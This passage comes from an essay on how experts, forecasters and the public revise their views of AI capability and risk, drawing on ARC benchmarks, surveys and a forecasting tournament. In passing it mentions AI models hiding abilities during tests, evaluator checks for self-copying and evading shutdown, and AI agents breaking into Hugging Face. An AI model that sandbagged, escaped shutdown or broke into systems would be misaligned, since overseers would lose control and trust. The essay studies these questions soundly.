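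The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) gives more practical reasons why a test result can mean less for a machine than for a person. The machine may have seen the questions in training, may fail on reworded versions, or may rely on an accidental cue in the test. One system learned to identify malignant skin tumours partly from the presence of a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours tended not to include one. Mitchell favours varying each question and the idea behind it to see whether the machine still succeeds, as psychologists do with children. Her examples of GPT-4's mistakes are now out of date, but tests can still contain accidental cues.

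The mathematics of 2026 largely answers her first worry, since a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Chollet could still object that developers produced the skill through enormous amounts of mathematical training. That would be a reason not to call the models intelligent, but it wouldn't cast doubt on their ability to do mathematics.

### The charge of evasion

In their *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks accuse critics of holding machines to standards that they don't apply to people. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they write that nobody looks inside another person's head to verify understanding. We infer it from what the person says and does, and although no single test is decisive, "evidence accumulates". This is the same reasoning as the five-task argument, but without the numbers. They also reject the objection that intelligence needs a body,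 calling it a bias "wielded only against AI", because people would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to them only by radio. Johnson reports Chen's complaint that critics expect a general intelligence to know everything and solve every problem, which no human can do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments at Daily Nous that it isn't bias to treat the same answer differently when it comes from a machine, because we know that other people produce their answers in roughly the way we do and that a team of engineers built the machine. He argued that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without having any intelligence.

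Maudlin is right that an answer's origin is evidence, and an observer may reasonably think success without general ability is more likely for a machine than for a person. But the look-up table proves less than he suggests. It shows that a system can in principle succeed without intelligence, whereas the observer has to judge how likely that is in practice, and the table might have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

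Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and colleagues adjust a test themselves. They first describe general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. But when critics point to tasks that involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric, even though their own description made humans the standard.

The clearest disagreement is about learning. Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. Chollet would agree that they are equally good at chess but say that the faster learner is more intelligent. More demonstrations won't settle this, because the two sides could agree on what a machine did and how much data it needed,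 yet still disagree about how intelligent it is. *Turing cycles* reasonably concludes that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so machines have it in one sense but not in another.

### A test that keeps changing

Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its history is the best case for judging his side of the argument. ARC has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each gives about three examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them.

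In 2019 Chollet said a human-level score would show that people could teach an AI, from a handful of examples, a wide range of tasks that normally need human-level fluid intelligence, the kind used on unfamiliar problems. He called this "highly speculative" and said it might prove as wrong as Allen Newell's hopes in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities.

In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80% on the test, above the human baseline, according to the blog post *Summits and Goalposts*. In 2019 that score would have meant human-level ability, but in 2025 Willison quoted Chollet as saying that the test had been the most basic one possible and that passing it showed "non-zero" ability.

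That is a large demotion, and it came after a machine had passed the test. In Chollet's defence, he had already stated his doubts about the test publicly, and he also revised his view of the machines. In 2019 he had compared deep learning systems to the table of stored answers, so even "non-zero" was a concession.

The ARC Prize foundation, which now runs the tests, released a harder version in 2025 and a third in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. Chollet had suggested an interactive format in 2019, so the foundation didn't invent it to make machines fail. *Summits and Goalposts* defends the whole series with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers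 kept adding circles to their model to fit each new observation, and predicted nothing new. On this view, critics resemble the Newtonians when they build a new test and say in advance what it measures, and the Ptolemaics when they only explain away the latest success.

Finding a task that current AI systems can't do is fairly easy, so a new test is justified only if its score also predicts something outside the test. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown this for ARC, and results from the summer of 2026 gave reason to doubt that ARC scores do this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*), although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

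OpenAI blamed its bad result on the official software, which it said threw away the model's reasoning between moves (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). People accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts when they dispute a test after a good result, and OpenAI was disputing one after a bad result. But outsiders could check its complaint, and ARC Prize later published scores for both set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison.

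Zeng and colleagues had reached 99% on the public games in July with older models, by having the models write each game's rules as a program and test it. Chollet's question applies more strongly to that result, because people designed the method and some of the intelligence may be theirs.

The foundation has at least said when it will stop. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, its stated rule is that artificial general intelligence has arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. The rule is demanding, because a machine would fall short if it failed a single such problem, even if it could do everything else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will test whether machines can create genuinely new ideas. If most people couldn't do that either, the test would fall outside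 the foundation's rule.

### Signs of evasion

One sign that somebody is changing a test unreasonably is that she never stated one in advance. As the table showed, the right response to a success depends on how confident she was in the test beforehand. If nobody knows how confident she was, she can choose her row of the table afterwards. Opponents can prevent this by agreeing on a test beforehand, as some forecasters have tried to do.

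By contrast, the October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible and that benchmark scores don't show otherwise. The essay defends the thesis of an earlier book, so its position isn't new. But someone who gives G a probability of zero can't raise it in response to anything machines do, because updating on evidence multiplies the probability, and zero times anything is zero. Only a flaw in the argument for impossibility could change that person's mind.

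One-sided revision is another sign that someone is moving the goalposts unreasonably. When a machine passes a test, people should usually lower their confidence in the test and raise their estimate of the machine, at least slightly. Someone who repeatedly does only the first, without having found out how the machine works, is protecting a conclusion. Enthusiasts can do the reverse, treating every pass as proof of general intelligence and every failure as a fault in the test. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* declared generality "already achieved" with an earlier generation of models. The vocabulary has also shifted in the machines' favour. *Turing cycles* points out that people needed the term "AGI" only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover neural networks that nobody called AI in the 1990s.

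A replacement test is also suspicious if most humans would fail it. The observer in the example could learn something from a failure because she expected a machine with general ability to pass 90% of the time. People have general ability, so if only one person in a hundred can pass a test, failing it is hardly evidence against having that ability. Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake by not requiring revolutionary scientific discoveries. However, it is hard to decide which humans to use for comparison. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. ARC Prize addresses this by testing people on its games, which at least makes the comparison group explicit.

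### When the test is of danger

The same two beliefs apply to tests for danger, where G is the belief that a model could cause serious harm and B is the belief that only a dangerous model could pass the test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the sceptics Aaronson remembered from 2006 could reasonably decide that a break-out had been a poor test if, for instance, an investigation found that the agents had needed little skill to get in. Without such a finding, she should be more worried than before, even if she also trusts the test less.

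Mistakes about danger do more harm than mistakes about intelligence. With the numbers from the first example, a machine that passes the test still has a 76% chance of lacking the property being tested. An observer who declines to call it intelligent will probably be right, and it does little harm if she is wrong. But if the property is the ability to cause a catastrophe, the 24% chance that the machine has it is ample reason to take precautions, even if she rejects the test as unreliable.

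People who warn about AI can be one-sided too. If someone treats every test a model passes as proof of danger, and explains every failure by saying that the model hid its abilities, no test result could change her mind. Models may hide abilities, so her explanation could sometimes be correct, but she should say before the test what evidence of hiding she would expect to find.

Comparing models with ordinary people is less useful here, because a model could be dangerous through skills that few people have, such as designing a pathogen. A replacement test deserves distrust if a model can pass it only by doing the damage. For example, someone who said they would worry when AI agents could break into a company's computers might now say they will worry when agents have shut down a power grid. The new test cannot give any warning before the harm occurs.

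## Did experts and forecasters change their minds?

Forecasters attach a date or a probability to an event, so anyone can later check how wrong they were and whether the error changed their next forecast. AI researchers and professional forecasters have recorded thousands of such forecasts since 2016. As a group, they now expect AI to do more, and sooner. Their estimates of how dangerous it will be have changed much less, and have sometimes fallen.

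### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 21% of the 1,634 people invited responded. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The researchers also asked when machines could do every occupation.

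| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. In the previous six years, which included AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie and the release of GPT-3, the forecast had moved by only one year. Each survey took a new sample instead of following the same people, and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. But respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the larger sample probably didn't cause the jump.

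The dates are not very reliable. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. People with a settled view of when machines will outperform them would not give such different answers. But AI Impacts used both wordings in each survey, so the change between surveys is better evidence than any single date.

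Experts had also given a date in the 2040s before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of experts in which the median respondent expected even odds around 2040 to 2050. The respondents and the definition were different, so the comparison is loose. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included a small panel who had also answered in 2016. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

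Forecasts for particular tasks changed less than the overall date. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues add that 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey now had later dates. Part of that may be an artefact of the method, which fits a curve to future years and cannot record that a machine has already done a task. Some of the 2016 forecasts were probably too optimistic.

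The forecast for mathematics, by contrast, was much too late. In October 2023 the researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, within 27 years, but it did so in about three.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of math contest problems, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this surprisingly bold and wasn't sure that his own range of predictions would have included 50%. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022. The forecasters also expected the best score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, to reach 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%.

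In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt told a workshop that progress had been much faster than forecast. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he wrote that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, so he had registered his own forecasts for the following year. This was a good response to a surprise because other people could check those forecasts.

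The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament repeated the exercise in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or another field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

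The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. On the 38 questions with known answers, most of which weren't about AI, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a forecast of no change. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on the AI benchmarks.

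Forecasters seem to have learned from this. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, including a hard mathematics test, and fairly close on two others. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test, partly because some respondents thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate the trend.

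In 2026, progress outran the forecasts again. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January prediction about software tasks had proved clearly too conservative by early March. Its author had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that this prediction had failed too, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous. By contrast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which already expected rapid progress, reports dates only slightly earlier than before.

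The forecaster Robert de Neufville changed his mind about whether the best language models can compete with the best human forecasters. In 2025 he wrote that they couldn't, and he suspected that such models weren't the right tool. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close. One reason is that models can solve important open problems in mathematics, which answered his doubt about whether they could produce insights of their own. He has an interest in this conclusion because he works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but AI agents did hold five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest that August.

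### The same people, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides better evidence about individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The median expert in the survey's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a million-dollar mathematics problem by 2040, and AI solved one the following autumn.

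The panel rated how important AI will be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The ratings used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. Although the overall average rose slightly, 11% of participants lowered their rating by more than a point. Another 15% raised theirs by more than a point, and the remaining 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

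In 2022, superforecasters were much more sceptical than experts that AI would soon become generally capable. By spring 2026, they no longer were. Both groups thought there was about an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive this century. If it does, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

LEAP defined AGI in terms of outperforming skilled professionals at an affordable cost, but it asked respondents when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Their answers therefore combine forecasts of what machines will do and what experts will admit, and a respondent who expects colleagues to move the goalposts should give a later date. The institute had earlier revised its first report after readers objected to how it presented another question that asked people to predict others' answers.

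### Hofstadter and Hinton

In 2023 two famous researchers explained publicly why they had changed their minds. Douglas Hofstadter had thought less of chess after Deep Blue, but GPT-4 made him doubt his own theory of the mind. He had argued for decades that thought depends on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. GPT-4 is a kind of network in which signals pass in one direction to produce each word, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from such a network. He had also assumed that machines rivaling humans were too far off to worry about, but machines had since succeeded at chess, Go and translation, one after another.

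Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away." Within days he shortened this to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The new chatbots impressed him, as did an earlier Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, but his main reason was a comparison with the brain. He had spent years trying to make artificial networks more like brains, assuming this would improve them. He came to suspect that the artificial ones already learned better in some respects, because a language model with perhaps a hundredth of the brain's connections holds far more knowledge than any one person. Many copies of a model can also train on different material and immediately pool what they learn, which people can't do.

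A demonstration mattered to each man because it contradicted a specific belief he held about how minds work. Both also became more afraid as they became more impressed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, knew the same models but still dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity. People who change their minds attract more attention than those who don't, so these two cases don't show how researchers in general reacted.

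### Did surprise about capability change estimates of risk?

The surveys suggest that most researchers did not change their minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 and again in 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% both times, and the average went from 15.7% to 16.2%, although the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. The median also stayed at 10% on a question about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome. On a broader question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the average probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, so a real shift of three or four points in the average could have gone unnoticed.

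Forecasters say that faster AI progress should raise their estimates of its risks. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts for the chance that, before 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The rapid scenario is extreme, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work, and presenting the scenarios side by side encourages people to give different answers. But these experts have said in advance how much rapid progress should worry them, and later waves of the survey can show whether their forecasts change accordingly.

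The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't help in deciding whose fears to trust. A sceptic who was badly wrong about the Olympiad can fairly reply that accuracy on such questions hasn't yet been linked to accuracy about extinction, or to any particular view of it.

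Some people did become more worried. A reader commenting on Steinhardt's first results, *AI Forecasting One Year In*, wrote that the post had probably made them feel gloomier about AI risk than any other on the forum that year, "Perhaps for no particularly good reason." But there is a reason, because if good forecasters give a tiny probability to an advance that then happens, they may also fail to see a dangerous one coming.

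### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, all with expertise in the subject. They asked each participant for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

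For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their average had fallen from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%.

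Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. The groups also largely agreed that very capable AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics thought that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that theoretical arguments count for little without real examples. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

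Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because most of the field's leading figures had just signed a public statement, probably the one-sentence warning about extinction that Hinton signed that May. For these three, a demonstration of capability lowered perceived risk because of how other people reacted to it.

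### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all due to be settled by 2030, and asked participants to estimate the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. They then calculated what each participant's estimate would have to be if the answer was no.

Their example is someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen. If it does, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her current estimate: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If the average were 22%, she would already have grounds to lower her estimate to that.

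A crux is valuable if it is likely to change her estimate a lot. An event that would halve her estimate but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is worth almost nothing as a crux, because she will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen. The crux in the example would be expected to remove about 5% of her uncertainty, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether the catastrophe occurs. The best question for the typical concerned participant removed roughly the same amount, while the typical sceptic's best question removed nearly 10%.

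The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk for five of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group: if yes / if no | Sceptics: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI causes two events with large and rising death tolls | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
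| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

AI's mathematical results in 2026 astonished mathematicians, but by these figures they should barely change either group's views, and the concerned participants would, if anything, become slightly less concerned. Participants gave those answers after about ten minutes' thought. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something important, though they might also simply defer to those colleagues.

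After about an hour's thought, the concerned group's median estimate fell to 17% on the assumption that the deadly events happened. In a ten-minute forecast on a similar question, it had risen to 37%. Both answers make sense, because such events would show that AI is dangerous and would also push governments to act. They can therefore raise or lower a well-informed person's estimate, depending on how much that person trusts the government response.

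### The crux that both sides accepted

The question about evaluators was the best crux the two groups shared. The question is whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade attempts to shut them down outside the laboratory.

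Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how the results would affect the disagreement between a typical pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the three abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

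The best shared question in the study was expected to close about a twentieth of the disagreement. Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a probability of about 22% and calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than at the start. Weighting the two gaps directly by that probability gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%.

Even that depends on a yes from the evaluators being less likely than Yael thinks. Using her estimate of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own estimate to fall.

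Events since 2023 have made a yes look more likely. METR also measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median LEAP expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither event settles the question, because completing long tasks and breaking into a company don't show that a model can copy itself or survive a shutdown. But if the chance of a yes is now one half, Blake's and Yael's answers imply an expected gap of nearly 25 points, which is wider than their initial gap.

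They might also disagree about whether the answer was yes, because a model could evade shutdown by keeping spare copies with several cloud providers, or it might have to break into secure data centres, which is far harder. One sceptic said in 2023 that a yes might be "Yes, but only barely", wouldn't require any harm to humans, and would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. If he says the same after a yes, he won't have moved the goalposts, because he raised these objections beforehand. Some concerned participants said a yes would reassure them slightly, since it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

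A yes would still raise the sceptics' median tenfold, to 1%, and one of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People who think this way can agree on what governments should do while disagreeing about the probability.

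## Did public opinion shift as AI advanced?

Pollsters usually ask people how worried they are about AI, or whether it will do more harm than good, and seldom ask for probabilities like the ones Blake and Yael gave. Americans' answers are more negative than they were in 2021, but most of the change in the longest series came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. Much larger advances since then have coincided with less visible changes in opinion.

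OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The best evidence about its effect on public opinion comes from a few research teams that had surveyed people before the release and could ask the same questions again.

### Before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Joachim Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of about 1,500 people each in Switzerland, one before ChatGPT came out and one after. Respondents said how acceptable it was to use AI in various kinds of decisions. The share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

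The views of American local politicians shifted more. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022, and 504 in 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

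Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. The two parties had similar expectations of what AI would do but differed more over what government should do about it.

Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more jumps of this size as AI advances. They admit they can't rule out other influences, and GPT-4, several image generators and a surge of AI bills in legislatures all arrived between the two waves.

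Stony Brook University's *What does the American public really think of AI?* describes two surveys by its researchers Jason Jones and Steven Skiena. They asked nearly 500 Americans in March 2021, and a similar number in April 2023, about a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can. People in the second sample believed more strongly that such a system was possible and were more firmly against giving it the same rights as a human being. Both samples weakly favoured building it, and support did not change significantly between them.

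People might oppose rights more strongly because they want to defend human uniqueness, or because they had given the question little thought in 2021, when such a machine seemed remote. The comparison is also flawed because the two samples came from different services. Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so Jones and Skiena recruited the second sample through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. If Prolific's users are more enthusiastic about technology than the average American, that could explain part of the rise in belief.

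### Changed minds and new voices

Unlike these surveys, a Danish panel shows how many individuals changed their minds, although only about AI in healthcare. Researchers asked the same 5,899 people in spring 2022 and in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. The share who saw net benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw net risks rose from 3.3% to 6.7%.

By 2024, a fifth of the panel had tried ChatGPT. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who tried it came to see net benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't. Adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of that change were about three times as high for those who had tried it. Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, trying ChatGPT made no clear difference to whether they became more positive or more negative.

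These people chose for themselves whether to try ChatGPT, so those who did may have been warming to AI anyway. They were younger, better educated and more often male than the rest. The panel was also unusual, since about half its members had diabetes and most were in or near their sixties. Still, the results suggest that first-hand experience mainly moves the undecided, and that it moved them in the opposite direction from the public as a whole.

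Overall sentiment can also change because different people join the discussion. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The study analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between the launch and 1 February 2023. The tone became more critical over those two months, mainly because people who were more sceptical joined in, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to post early and favourably, while people whose work depended on writing joined later and were more sceptical.

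Tweets are an imperfect record of belief, since an enthusiast who lost interest in ChatGPT may have stopped posting about it instead of announcing a change of mind. The study also covered only two months. But it is a real example of how a group can seem to move the goalposts when most of its members haven't.

### American polls since 2021

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for six years. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026.

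The latest Pew survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, a month after an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem. Opinion therefore stayed flat from 2023 through most of the progress that changed Karpathy's and Aaronson's minds. Perhaps nearly everyone inclined to worry was already worried by 2023. Or people may have reacted to AI's arrival in ordinary life, which happened once, and paid little attention to its later improvement.

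Other series have been less steady. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), then asked again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, published a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published one from June 2025.

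| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points while AI models were improving quickly. The first reading came a few weeks after the release of GPT-4 and an open letter in which researchers and executives called for a pause in AI development, so the news may have affected concern more than what the models could do. Concern recovered quickly in 2025, rising from 37% in March to 43% in June. From December 2024 to June 2025, the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%.

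Small differences in this series are weak evidence of a change in opinion because the polls differed. In April 2023 the extinction question came third in a three-question poll, whereas the June 2025 survey was longer and included only US citizens. A ten-point fall is harder to explain by such differences, especially since Gallup's figures also fell and then recovered.

### What the public thinks AI can do

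Feelings about AI have changed more than beliefs about its abilities. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share saying AI is worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the difference went to "about as well". The share saying AI is better rose only for helping students with their work, from 26% to 29%. Americans still judged AI worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

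This change is modest for three years in which AI went from writing plausible essays to proving theorems. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. These answers are no sign of moving the goalposts, because people were acknowledging more AI ability, though slowly.

Quinnipiac also asked people what they would want to rely on if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a similar attitude from Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI handling tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and 30% were comfortable. Further demonstrations of accuracy may not change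 this attitude much, since most people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a human involved even when told to assume the AI was more accurate.

### Either side of the Hugging Face break-in

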